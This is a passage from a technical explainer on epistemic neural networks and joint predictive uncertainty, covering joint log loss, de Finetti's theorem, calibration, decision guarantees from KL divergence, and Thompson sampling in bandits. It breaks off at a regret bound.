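# Epistemic neural networks and joint predictive uncertainty in reward and decision models

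## Marginal and joint predictions

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and returns a probability for each possible label. Researchers usually train and score such networks one input at a time. A prediction about the label of a single input is called a marginal prediction. A joint prediction gives probabilities to combinations of labels for several inputs, such as the probability that two people who look at the same picture will both call it a cat. Unlike marginal predictions, joint predictions show whether more data would reduce the network's doubt about a label. This matters for any system that acts on its predictions and learns from the results.

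The case for judging networks by their joint predictions comes largely from DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team. Its members, including Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy, published several papers on it starting in 2021. Some of the underlying mathematics dates to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's work in the 1920s.

### Rabbit or duck

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) starts with a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. The network can give the same marginal prediction, a probability of 0.5 for each answer, in two different situations. The drawing may be ambiguous, so that half of all people see a rabbit, or everyone may see the same animal and the network has had too little data to learn which one.

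Now ask for the labels that two random people would give to this one drawing. Two quite different joint predictions agree with the same marginal prediction:

| First label, second label | Ambiguous drawing | Too little data |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In both columns the probability that the first person answers "rabbit" is the sum of the top two rows, 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the prediction for the second person once the first has answered:

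$$P(y_2 \mid y_1) = \frac{P(y_1, y_2)}{P(y_1)}$$

For the ambiguous drawing, if the first person says "rabbit", the probability that the second also says "rabbit" is still 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. When the uncertainty comes from too little data, the same calculation gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, so a single label removes all the uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more data would reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty is doubt that would remain however much data one gathered. The order of a joint prediction, written $\tau$, is the number of labels it covers, so a marginal prediction has order 1 and the columns above have order 2.

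An ordinary network can produce a joint prediction of any order if one simply multiplies its marginal predictions together:

$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \hat P(y_t)$$

But multiplying the marginal probabilities treats the labels as independent, so for the drawing it always yields the "ambiguous" column, and all uncertainty is treated as aleatoric. An ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data, can avoid this. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles, describes two ensembles whose averaged prediction is uniform over the labels. In one, every member gives each label the same probability. In the other, the members are individually confident but contradict one another. The spread among members describes the epistemic uncertainty, and each member's own prediction estimates the aleatoric part. Multiplying each member's label probabilities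 before averaging over members keeps their disagreement in the joint prediction. The epistemic neural network gets the same effect from an extra random input, the epistemic index.

### Why an unknown truth ties labels together

The answers of two strangers depend on each other only because the share of people who see a rabbit is unknown. The strangers do not confer, so if that share were known, the first answer would add nothing to the prediction of the second.

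A coin makes this exact. Let $p$ be its probability of heads, and suppose $p$ is unknown. Given $p$, tosses are independent, so two heads in a row have probability $p^2$. A predictor who must average over possible values of $p$ assigns two heads the probability $E[p^2]$, whereas multiplying the marginal predictions would give $E[p]^2$. The gap between these is

$$E[p^2] - E[p]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

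The excess probability of two heads is therefore the variance of the unknown $p$, a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty. The excess is zero for a coin known to be fair. For a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, as in the right-hand column for the drawing. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) uses this relation in regression, where the correlation a model predicts between two answers to the same input measures its epistemic uncertainty.

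De Finetti's theorem runs the argument in reverse. A sequence of labels is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of the labels, so heads, heads, tails is as likely as tails, heads, heads. According to the theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity at random and then drawn every label independently from the same distribution, set by that quantity. Anyone who thinks the order of such a sequence is irrelevant must therefore predict as though the labels depended on a fixed but unknown truth. The sequence must be infinite because the result can fail for finite ones. For example, two labels that always differ are exchangeable if both orders are equally likely, but independent flips of a coin with a hidden bias could not produce them.

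Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, explain that the hidden quantity in an infinite exchangeable sequence is a function of the labels. The bias of a coin, for instance, is the long-run share of heads, so epistemic uncertainty about the coin is uncertainty about future tosses. In their numerical example, the unknown mean has variance $\sigma^2$ after some data, and each observation adds noise of variance $s^2$. A prediction of the next observation has variance $\sigma^2 + s^2$, and the two parts cannot be recovered from that total alone. The average of a long run of future observations has variance close to $\sigma^2$, because the noise cancels out. According to *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024), a practical benefit is that ordinary validation loss on held-out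 data can measure the quality of a model's uncertainty, even though nobody ever observes the hidden quantity.

The classification setting has the same structure with inputs added. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) calls the unknown rule that gives each input its label probabilities the "environment". Labels are independent given the environment but dependent when it is unknown, and training data reduce this dependence only to the extent that they identify the environment. Exact Bayesian inference averages the predictions of all possible environments, weighting each environment by its probability given the training data. The result is the posterior predictive, the best prediction possible from those data and that prior. Nobody can compute it for networks of realistic size, so practical methods approximate it.

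### Scoring a joint prediction

The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction assigned to the label that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss is 0 if the prediction assigned that label a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if it assigned 0.5, and infinite if it assigned 0. Joint log loss applies the same rule to the whole combination of labels, giving $-\ln \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$.

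A loss of 3 nats is hard to read alone, since part of it may come from noise that no predictor could avoid. Wen and colleagues therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a prediction $\hat P$ lies from the posterior predictive $\bar P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, \hat P) = \sum_{y_1,\dots,y_\tau} \bar P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)\,\ln \frac{\bar P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)}{\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)}$$

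The divergence is zero when the predictor's distribution matches the posterior predictive and positive otherwise. On average it differs from the log loss only by a term that does not depend on the predictor, so the two scores rank predictors identically. Log loss can be computed from test data, while the divergence requires the posterior predictive. Divergences reported in different papers may not be comparable, because the baseline can differ. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measures divergence from the true environment instead, and on that scale even exact Bayesian inference generally scores above zero.

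The value of joint log loss for judging a learner comes from the chain rule of probability. Any joint prediction factors into a marginal prediction of the first label, a prediction of the second given the first, and so on. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} -\ln \hat P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The equation omits the inputs for brevity. Each term on the right is a one-step loss, taken after updating on all the earlier labels. Joint log loss is thus the total loss of a predictor that repeatedly predicts a label, sees the answer and updates by Bayes' rule. Marginal log loss includes only the first step, before any learning.

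Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning, and Active Sampling*, conclude from this identity that marginal loss is the right score for a model that stays fixed after training, and joint loss for one that keeps learning. Updating in the identity means conditioning, or dividing one joint probability by another, without retraining. A network retrained by gradient descent on the new labels may well learn something different from what its joint prediction implies. Kirsch and colleagues hoped that conditioning could replace retraining altogether, but their first experiments, on images of handwritten digits, left them doubtful that current approximations are good enough in large networks.

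### Two agents and one coin

Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and joint scores with a coin of unknown bias. Agent 1 is certain that the probability of heads is 2/3. Agent 2 believes that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives these possibilities probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Both agents give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, so they receive the same marginal score.

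Suppose five tosses all come up heads. Agent 1 incurs a log loss of $-\ln(2/3) = 0.405$ nats on every toss, for a joint log loss of 2.03. Agent 2 has the same loss on the first toss, but then assigns probability 1 to heads because, under its assumption, the coin must have only heads. Its later losses are therefore zero, and its joint log loss is 0.41. If Agent 2's assumption correctly describes the uncertainty that remains given the data, Agent 1's expected divergence is zero at order 1 and about 2.55 nats at order 5.

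If one of the five tosses lands tails, the ranking reverses. Agent 2 gave every mixed sequence a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, while Agent 1 has a loss of 2.72 nats for four heads and a tail. If the coin does land heads two times in three, five tosses produce a mixed sequence about 86 per cent of the time. Joint log loss therefore penalizes overstating epistemic uncertainty as well as omitting it, so a method cannot improve its score simply by making its predictions vary more.

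Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen et al., 2022) describes a bag of coins in which each coin's bias is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, independently of the others, makes perfect marginal predictions before any toss but learns nothing from the outcomes. If one coin gives five heads in a row, the agent's log loss is 3.47 nats. The exact Bayesian predictions for heads rise from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6, a loss of 1.79 nats. If the coin instead gives three heads and two tails, the Bayesian predictor has the higher loss, 4.09 nats against 3.47.

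The bag example also shows that a predictor can be wrong about how uncertainty is shared between inputs. An agent that applies what it learns from one coin to all the others does perfectly on any batch of tosses from a single coin, but is useless for choosing between coins. This failure is one reason for dyadic sampling, which tests an agent on many repeats of two inputs rather than of a single input.

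### Calibration and confidence scores

Researchers more often check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. Calibration does not separate the model's ignorance from randomness in the outcome. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at a large group of X-ray scans and predicts, for each one, a 50 per cent chance that the bone will need a cast. If half of the patients need casts, the prediction is calibrated, whether every scan is a toss-up or half the scans clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly do not.

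Two independent medical opinions per scan would tell these situations apart. Toss-up scans would yield all four combinations of "cast" and "no cast" equally often, and clear-cut scans would yield only matching pairs. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this fact. Their network predicts pairs of answers to the same question, and they measure how much its prediction of one answer improves when it can look at the other. For an answer $y$ the epistemic variance is

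$$\hat P(y)\,\bigl[\hat P(y \mid y) - \hat P(y)\bigr]$$

where $\hat P(y \mid y)$ is the probability of seeing $y$ again after seeing it once. The ambiguous drawing gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and the drawing with too little data gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. They prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, this quantity correctly measures how far the true probabilities vary among inputs that the model cannot tell apart.

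The proof requires a second label for every training input, and most datasets have only one. With single labels, separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty depends partly on assumptions about which environments are likely. Those assumptions can be wrong, so a model that can make joint predictions may still make poor ones. In a small demonstration by Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions) were both confident and wrong because they could not represent the true pattern.

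Still, methods with similar calibration have differed in joint accuracy in experiments. *The Neural Testbed* compared seven tuned methods on small artificial classification problems. Their average calibration errors all fell between 0.078 and 0.085, and their accuracies between 79.0 and 79.6 per cent. Their divergences at order 10 ranged from 0.947 to 1.375, and the method with the lowest divergence had a slightly larger calibration error than the method with the highest.

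The probability of the top label is a confidence score that mixes epistemic doubt, which comes from too little data, with doubt that comes from ambiguity in the input. Ahdritz and colleagues analyse a standard score that isolates the epistemic part by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their average. This score is 0.69 nats for the drawing with too little data and zero for the ambiguous drawing. But it gives only one number per input, so it cannot show how doubts about different inputs are related.

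When a network sees two different drawings by an artist whose work is new to it, it may give rabbit and duck a probability of 0.5 each for both drawings, even though everyone would agree on what each one shows. Both drawings then get an epistemic score of 0.69. If the artist only ever draws one kind of animal, the joint prediction puts 0.5 on two rabbits and 0.5 on two ducks, and a label for one drawing also identifies the other. If the artist picks an animal afresh each time, every combination has a probability of 0.25, and a label for one drawing gives no information about the other. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so only the joint prediction shows how many labels are needed.

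## When a single decision needs the joint prediction

A system often has to act on what it knows now, with no chance to collect another label first. Osband and colleagues describe such a one-shot decision with a reward function $r(a, y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for each action $a$ and each combination of $\tau$ labels. The system picks its action before the labels appear. The best action maximizes the expected reward under the posterior predictive $\bar P$:

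$$\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_\tau} \bar P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)\, r(a, y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$$

A real system has only its own prediction $\hat P$, so it maximizes the same sum with $\hat P$ in place of $\bar P$. How much reward it loses by doing this depends on the quality of the prediction and the form of the reward.

### When marginal predictions are enough

Suppose the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one label, $r = \sum_t r_t(a, y_t)$. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. The expected reward is then

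$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \sum_{y_t} \bar P(y_t)\, r_t(a, y_t)$$

Only marginal predictions appear in this formula, so the joint prediction is irrelevant. A shop that earns a fixed margin on each sale can maximize its average profit with a separate forecast for each product, even if a cold week would reduce sales of all of them. If a bad enough week would bankrupt the shop, the reward is no longer a sum of separate terms, and the shop needs to know how likely the products are to sell poorly at the same time.

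*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for systems that predict the average values of unknown quantities and then pass them to an optimizer. This two-stage method loses nothing when the objective is linear in the unknown quantities. It can also handle products of two quantities, such as demand multiplied by travel time, if they are independent given the inputs.

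### Two films for an unknown user

Wen and colleagues give an example in which the reward is not a sum. A service recommends two of four films and succeeds if the user likes at least one. Users come in two equally common types, and the service does not know which type the user is. Each film and each type has two numbers. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score $s$, and the user likes the film with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Film 1 has the numbers (10, −10) and type 1 has (1, 0), so the score is 10 and a type 1 user likes film 1 with probability 0.99995.

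| User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Unknown type | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The marginal predictions in the bottom row favour films 3 and 4. A user of either type dislikes both with probability 0.27 × 0.50, or about 13 per cent. Films 1 and 2 have lower marginal probabilities, but a user of either type is almost certain to like one of them, and dislikes both only about once in 22,000 times.

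A service that multiplies its marginal predictions still makes the wrong choice, as a comparison of four of the possible pairs shows:

| Films | Expected number liked | Chance of at least one, marginals multiplied | Chance of at least one, joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.23 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

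If the service earned a fee for every film the user liked, the first column of figures would determine the right choice, films 3 and 4, and marginal predictions would be enough to find it. Multiplying the marginals gives nearly the right chance of at least one success for films 3 and 4, but its error for films 1 and 2 leads the service to wrongly turn that pair down.

Wen and colleagues concede that the example is deliberately simple. The link between films 1 and 2 comes entirely from not knowing the user's type, just as ignorance alone links the labels two strangers give one drawing.

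### How much false independence can cost

For some rewards, assuming independence can cause only a limited error. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2009) defines the correlation gap of a decision as its expected cost under the worst joint distribution that agrees with the marginal predictions, divided by its expected cost under independence. If each additional event adds less cost than the one before, this ratio is at most $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58.

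The chance of at least one success has this form. If $n$ events each have probability $1/n$ and exactly one always occurs, the chance of at least one is 1. If they are independent, it is $1-(1-1/n)^n$, which falls towards 0.63 as $n$ grows. For two events the values are 1 and 0.75, as for films 1 and 2. Multiplying the marginals therefore never understates the chance of a success by more than a factor of 1.58, but it can overstate it by much more. If a user likes either all of ten films or none, and each film has a marginal probability of 0.1, the true chance of at least one success is 0.1, but multiplying the marginals gives 0.65.

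When each additional event adds more cost than the one before, the gap can grow exponentially with the number of events. Agrawal and colleagues describe a supplier who buys capacity before knowing which customers will order. For example, ten customers might each order with probability 0.5, while nine units cost 9 in advance, ten cost 12, and any unit bought later costs 1,024. If the orders are independent, all ten customers order with probability 1/1,024, so buying nine units has an expected total cost of 10. If a single unknown factor makes either all ten order or none, buying nine units has an expected total cost of 521, while buying ten would cost 12.

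A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the choice. Cameron and colleagues simulated a company that places one depot to serve 20 customers and wants to minimize travel time weighted by demand. At half of the 20 possible sites, a hidden factor such as the weather affected both demand and travel time. When the two rose together, the two-stage method underestimated the weighted times at those sites and tended to choose one of them by mistake. When one rose as the other fell, the method overestimated the times substantially but still tended to choose the right site. They used synthetic data because they found no public dataset with the raw inputs to a real problem of this kind. They found published planning methods for buses, ride-sharing and supply chains that multiply separately predicted quantities, but could not measure how much this harmed the resulting decisions.

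### Perfect marginals, random decisions

Osband and colleagues prove that even exact marginal predictions can be worthless for a decision (Theorem 1). For every order $\tau$, they construct a problem with $2^\tau$ actions in which the best action earns 1, but a system that multiplies exact marginal predictions and breaks ties at random does no better than one that picks an action blindly. The labels are exchangeable, so the result applies to ordinary supervised learning.

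At order 2, the construction fits the rabbit-or-duck drawing for which the network has too little data. Everyone sees the same animal, and each animal is equally likely. Write $y_t = 1$ if person $t$ sees a rabbit and $y_t = -1$ for a duck. An action guesses an animal for each of two people, written $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the same way, and the reward is

$$r(a, y_1, y_2) = 1 - \left(\frac{a_1 y_1 + a_2 y_2}{2}\right)^2$$

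Each product $a_t y_t$ is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. The reward is therefore 1 if exactly one guess is correct, and 0 otherwise.

| Guesses | Reward if both see a rabbit | Reward if both see a duck | True expected reward | Expected reward, marginals multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| duck, rabbit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
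| duck, duck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Two different guesses always earn 1. Multiplying the marginals makes all four label pairs equally likely, so every action has an expected reward of 0.5. The four actions therefore tie, and choosing among them at random earns 0.5 on average.

For larger even orders $\tau$, the reward is one minus the square of the average of all the products $a_t y_t$. Multiplying the marginals gives every action an expected reward of $1 - 1/\tau$, which is also what a random action earns on average. An action that guesses each animal equally often earns 1. The gap of $1/\tau$ shrinks from 0.5 at order 2 to 0.1 at order 10, where a random action earns 0.9, so doing no better than random is a less serious failure at higher orders.

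The gap is small only because of the tie. If the reward for every action except "all rabbits" is multiplied by 0.99, then at order 10 multiplying the marginals gives "all rabbits" a value of 0.9 and every other action 0.891. The system chooses "all rabbits" and earns nothing, because its guesses are either all correct or all wrong. The balanced actions would have earned 0.99. Using exact marginals therefore loses 0.99 at any even order, which is far worse than random guessing.

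### A guarantee from the joint prediction

Accurate joint predictions rule out such losses. Theorem 2 of Osband and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues also prove, applies to any reward function with values between 0 and 1. If $a^*$ is the best action under $\bar P$ and $\hat a$ is the action that looks best under $\hat P$, then

$$E_{\bar P}[r(\hat a)] \;\ge\; E_{\bar P}[r(a^*)] - \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, \hat P)}$$

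The proof uses the total variation distance $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one distribution with the other changes the expected reward of a fixed action by at most $\delta$. This gives a chain of three steps:

$$E_{\bar P}[r(a^*)] \le E_{\hat P}[r(a^*)] + \delta \le E_{\hat P}[r(\hat a)] + \delta \le E_{\bar P}[r(\hat a)] + 2\delta$$

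The first and last steps swap the distributions, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ maximizes the expected reward under $\hat P$. By Pinsker's inequality, $\delta \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so $2\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Wen and colleagues' proof omits the last swap but allows an error of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for the first, so the bound is the same.

Since the theorem holds for every such reward function, a developer could in principle approve a model before knowing which decisions it will support. But the model must be very accurate. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires a divergence of at most 0.005 nats for the whole combination of labels, which at order 10 is an average of 0.0005 nats per label. Once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed 1.

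The examples above lie beyond that point. In the order-2 drawing problem, the true prediction gives each matching pair probability 0.5 and the multiplied marginals give it 0.25, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The bound is 1.18 and the actual shortfall is 0.5. For the four films, the divergence is about 0.75 nats, the bound is 1.22, and the service's shortfall is only 0.13. No sharper inequality could give a useful guarantee for every reward at 0.69 nats, because the order-2 problem with adjusted rewards has exactly that divergence and a shortfall of 0.99.

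A model with a large divergence can still lead to good decisions. If a model gives zero probability to an event whose true probability is 0.001, and is otherwise exact, its divergence is infinite. But the total variation distance is 0.001, so no decision based on the model can lose more than 0.002.

The bound also applies to the divergence averaged over inputs, so a model that does well on random batches may still do badly on the batch that matters for a decision.

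### What real data can confirm

The guarantee compares a model with the posterior predictive. That distribution depends on a prior, which is an assumption about which environments are likely before any data arrive. In a synthetic test, researchers choose the prior. With real data, nobody knows the right prior, so the model's divergence from the posterior predictive is unknown.

A measured log loss is not enough to determine a model's divergence from the posterior predictive, because the divergence also depends on the posterior predictive's own loss. A model with an expected joint log loss of 3 nats makes optimal decisions if the posterior predictive's expected loss is also 3 nats, but the theorem guarantees nothing if that loss is 2 nats. Comparing two models gives only a lower bound on the worse model's divergence. If its expected loss is 0.2 nats higher than the better model's, its divergence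 is at least 0.2 nats, but the better model may still be far from the posterior predictive.

A wrong prior also causes a problem, because the theorem's expected reward is calculated under that prior. Suppose the prior rules out ambiguous drawings. If a system matches the resulting posterior predictive exactly, its expected reward for guessing one rabbit and one duck is 1, so it would reject a sure reward of 0.7. But if the drawing is in fact ambiguous, the two guesses earn only 0.5 on average, which is 0.2 less than the sure reward, even though the system's divergence is zero.

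Ahdritz and colleagues make a similar objection to Bayesian guarantees in general. These usually assume that the model can represent the true environment, which is often difficult or impossible to test. Their alternative is higher-order calibration, in which a model predicts a mixture of label distributions for each input. The model is calibrated in this sense if each predicted mixture matches the true distributions among all the inputs that receive it. With $k$ independent labels per input, one can check an approximate version by comparing predicted and observed combinations of $k$ labels, without assuming anything about the environment. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how to estimate calibration error from pairs of yes-or-no labels, for classifiers with a particular kind of perturbation.

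A model that passes the check at $k$ labels gives the correct expected reward, on average over inputs with the same prediction, for any decision that depends on $k$ labels of one input. This covers the drawing problem but not the film problem, whose reward depends on labels for different inputs. Repeated labels for film 1 cannot confirm how opinions of film 1 relate to opinions of film 2. Some labels also cannot be repeated. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur only once per patient.

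## Exploration and sequential decisions

When a system decides repeatedly, each action earns a reward and also produces data for later decisions. An action that looks no better than the others may be worth trying because its result would improve many later choices. A news service choosing articles for its readers faces this problem, as does a developer choosing which pairs of answers to send to human raters.

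### Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

The standard model of such problems is the multi-armed bandit. A learner has $K$ actions, or arms. In each round it picks one, sees the outcome and receives a reward, but it does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. Each arm's outcome probabilities are fixed but unknown to the learner.

Regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If arm $k$ pays $p_k$ on average, $A^*$ is the best arm and $A_t$ is the arm picked in round $t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

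$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} E\,[\,p_{A^*} - p_{A_t}\,]$$

Linear regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the learner keeps losing the same amount per round however long it plays. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round falls towards zero. Wen and colleagues study Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over all environments, weighted by the prior. Frequentist results instead bound the regret in a single fixed environment.

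Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, draws one plausible environment at random from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that is best in it. The learner then updates its beliefs on the outcome and draws again. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best under its current beliefs. Exact Thompson sampling requires samples from the posterior, which large neural networks can only approximate. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) surveys approximate methods and notes that their errors can cause too little or too much exploration.

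### One unknown action among known ones

Wen and colleagues describe a bandit in which all arms but one are known to be fair coins that give a reward of 1 for heads. The last arm either always gives a reward of 1 or never does, with equal probability. The marginal prediction for every arm is therefore a 50 per cent chance of a reward.

Over 100 rounds, a learner that sticks to a known arm earns 50 on average. If it tries the last arm first, it earns 100 when that arm pays. Otherwise it earns nothing in the first round and an average of 49.5 from a known arm in the other 99. The average across both cases is 74.75, only 0.25 less than if the learner knew from the start whether the last arm pays.

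Marginal predictions give no reason to try the last arm, so a learner that relies on them finds it only by luck. Wen and colleagues note that random choice takes about $K$ rounds on average to identify the best policy. The average rewards over 100 rounds are:

| Rule | 10 arms | 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick a known coin | 50 | 50 |
| Pick the highest marginal, break ties at random | 72.5 | 51.2 |
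| Thompson sampling | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Try the last arm first | 74.75 | 74.75 |

Thompson sampling draws either 0 or 1 as the last arm's rate, so it tries that arm with probability 0.5 per round until a pull reveals the true rate. Its regret is 0.5 regardless of the number of coins. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), which also tests neural agents, points out that joint predictions of order 2 are enough for this problem. These predictions distinguish the last arm from a coin, as they did the two cases of the rabbit-or-duck drawing.

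When there are only ten arms, breaking ties at random helps the marginal learner because it will probably try the last arm. If the coins gave a reward 51 per cent of the time, there would be no tie, and the learner would never try the last arm. Its total reward over 100 rounds would average 51, compared with 75.2 for a learner that tries the last arm first.

Drawing a random outcome from each marginal prediction does not solve the problem either. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, warn that a learner which samples one next outcome per action and picks the highest can have linear regret. In the ten-armed example, a learner that already knows the last arm always pays will sample a 1 for that arm, but about half of the nine coins will also come up 1, and it must break the tie at random. It picks the best arm in only 20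 per cent of rounds and loses an average of 0.4 per round. This loss continues indefinitely because the randomness in its choices comes from aleatoric uncertainty about the coins, which more data cannot reduce.

### Actions that share an unknown value

The last arm shows why a learner needs to relate outcomes of the same action at different times. It also needs to relate outcomes of different actions. In a constructed example, a learner has 1,000 untested actions that all pay the same unknown amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and one further action that is known to pay 1.

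A joint sample draws a single value for the whole group. The learner tries the group when this value exceeds 1, which happens with probability 0.16, the same as the probability that an untested action is best. If the learner instead samples each action's value independently from its correct marginal prediction, the largest of the 1,000 draws is almost certain to exceed 1, since the chance that none does is about $10^{-75}$. The learner therefore tries an untested action practically every time, although untested actions pay 1 less than the known action on average.

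If rewards carry no noise and the marginals update correctly, one try corrects the mistake. With noisy rewards, the mistake lasts much longer. Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 10 around a shared value of 0, and the average observed reward stays near 0. In the first 1,000 rounds, the joint sampler tries the group about 100 times and the independent sampler about 900 times, with an average regret of 1 per try. A learner that also updates each action separately does even worse, because it has to test all 1,000 actions before it stops, even without noise.

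For this reason, Wen and colleagues analyze bandits using predictions of whole vectors, with one outcome for each arm in each round. Their prior may relate the arms in any way.

### What an incremental learner must remember

Theorem 4.1 of Wen and colleagues shows that a learner that discards old data needs the information needed for joint predictions, even if it only has to predict the next label and its predictions do not affect the data.

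In the theorem, labelled examples arrive one at a time. After $t$ examples, which make up the dataset $\mathcal D_t$, the learner holds parameters $\theta_t$. It uses them to predict the next label and then computes $\theta_{t+1}$ from $\theta_t$, the new example and the time alone. Its score is the total KL divergence of its marginal predictions from the exact posterior ones. If the expected total from time $t$ to the end is at most $\epsilon$, then

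$$I(Y_{t+1:T};\, \theta_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) \;\ge\; I(Y_{t+1:T};\, \mathcal D_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) - \epsilon$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of nats by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The future labels are $Y_{t+1:T}$, and their inputs are $X_{t:T-1}$. The parameters must therefore retain all but at most $\epsilon$ nats of the information that the past data provide about the future labels jointly.

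The proof uses the chain rule to split a joint loss into one-step losses. The later updates do not use the old data, so they can be computed from $\theta_t$ as new labels arrive. Combining the resulting one-step predictions gives a joint prediction of all future labels, with a divergence no larger than the total of the one-step losses. If that total is small, $\theta_t$ has lost little of the information in the old data that helps predict future labels.

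Suppose the first label in a stream reveals whether a coin is fair or has two identical sides, but not which side is duplicated. The two kinds of coin are equally likely, and all later labels are tosses. A learner that stores only the current probability of heads, 0.5, predicts the first toss as well as possible. If that toss is heads, the next prediction should be 1 for a coin with identical sides and 0.5 for a fair one, but the learner did not store which kind it has. Its best guess is 0.75, which gives an average loss of 0.22 nats relative to a learner that kept the first label. Even if it updates optimally on every later toss, its total expected loss approaches 0.69 nats, the amount of information in the first label.

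The result depends on discarding the data. The update rule allows a learner to store the entire dataset in $\theta_t$, which makes the inequality hold trivially. Wen and colleagues consider this impractical for large data streams, where developers want fixed memory and fixed computation per step, as with ordinary gradient descent. If developers retrain a network from scratch on all past data, the theorem does not constrain the network itself, because the stored data still contains the information.

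Wen and colleagues also say that an incremental learner must be able to generate accurate joint predictions, but this claim is stronger than the inequality supports. The inequality concerns what someone could in principle infer from the network's parameters, and those parameters can contain information that the network's own joint predictions do not reflect. Wen and colleagues expect similar results for bandits but did not prove any.

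### A regret bound from joint predictions

For bandits, Wen and colleagues instead prove that good joint predictions are sufficient. Their approximate version of Thompson sampling applies to arms that pay 0 or 1, and repeats these steps in each round:

1. The learner generates $\tau$ imaginary rounds from its joint prediction, each with an outcome for all $K$ arms.
2. It treats these outcomes as data, updates the prior on them, and draws a payment rate for every arm from the result.
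3. It picks the arm with the highest drawn rate.
4. It observes the real outcome of that arm and updates its parameters.

The real history affects the choice only through the joint prediction. If that prediction is exact and $\tau$ grows without limit, the imaginary rounds identify one environment drawn from the posterior, and the procedure becomes exact Thompson sampling.

Theorem 5.1 assumes that, at every step, the joint prediction of the $\tau$ imaginary rounds has an expected divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from the exact one. Then

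$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12 K T \ln K} \;+\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}\,T \;+\; \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;T$$

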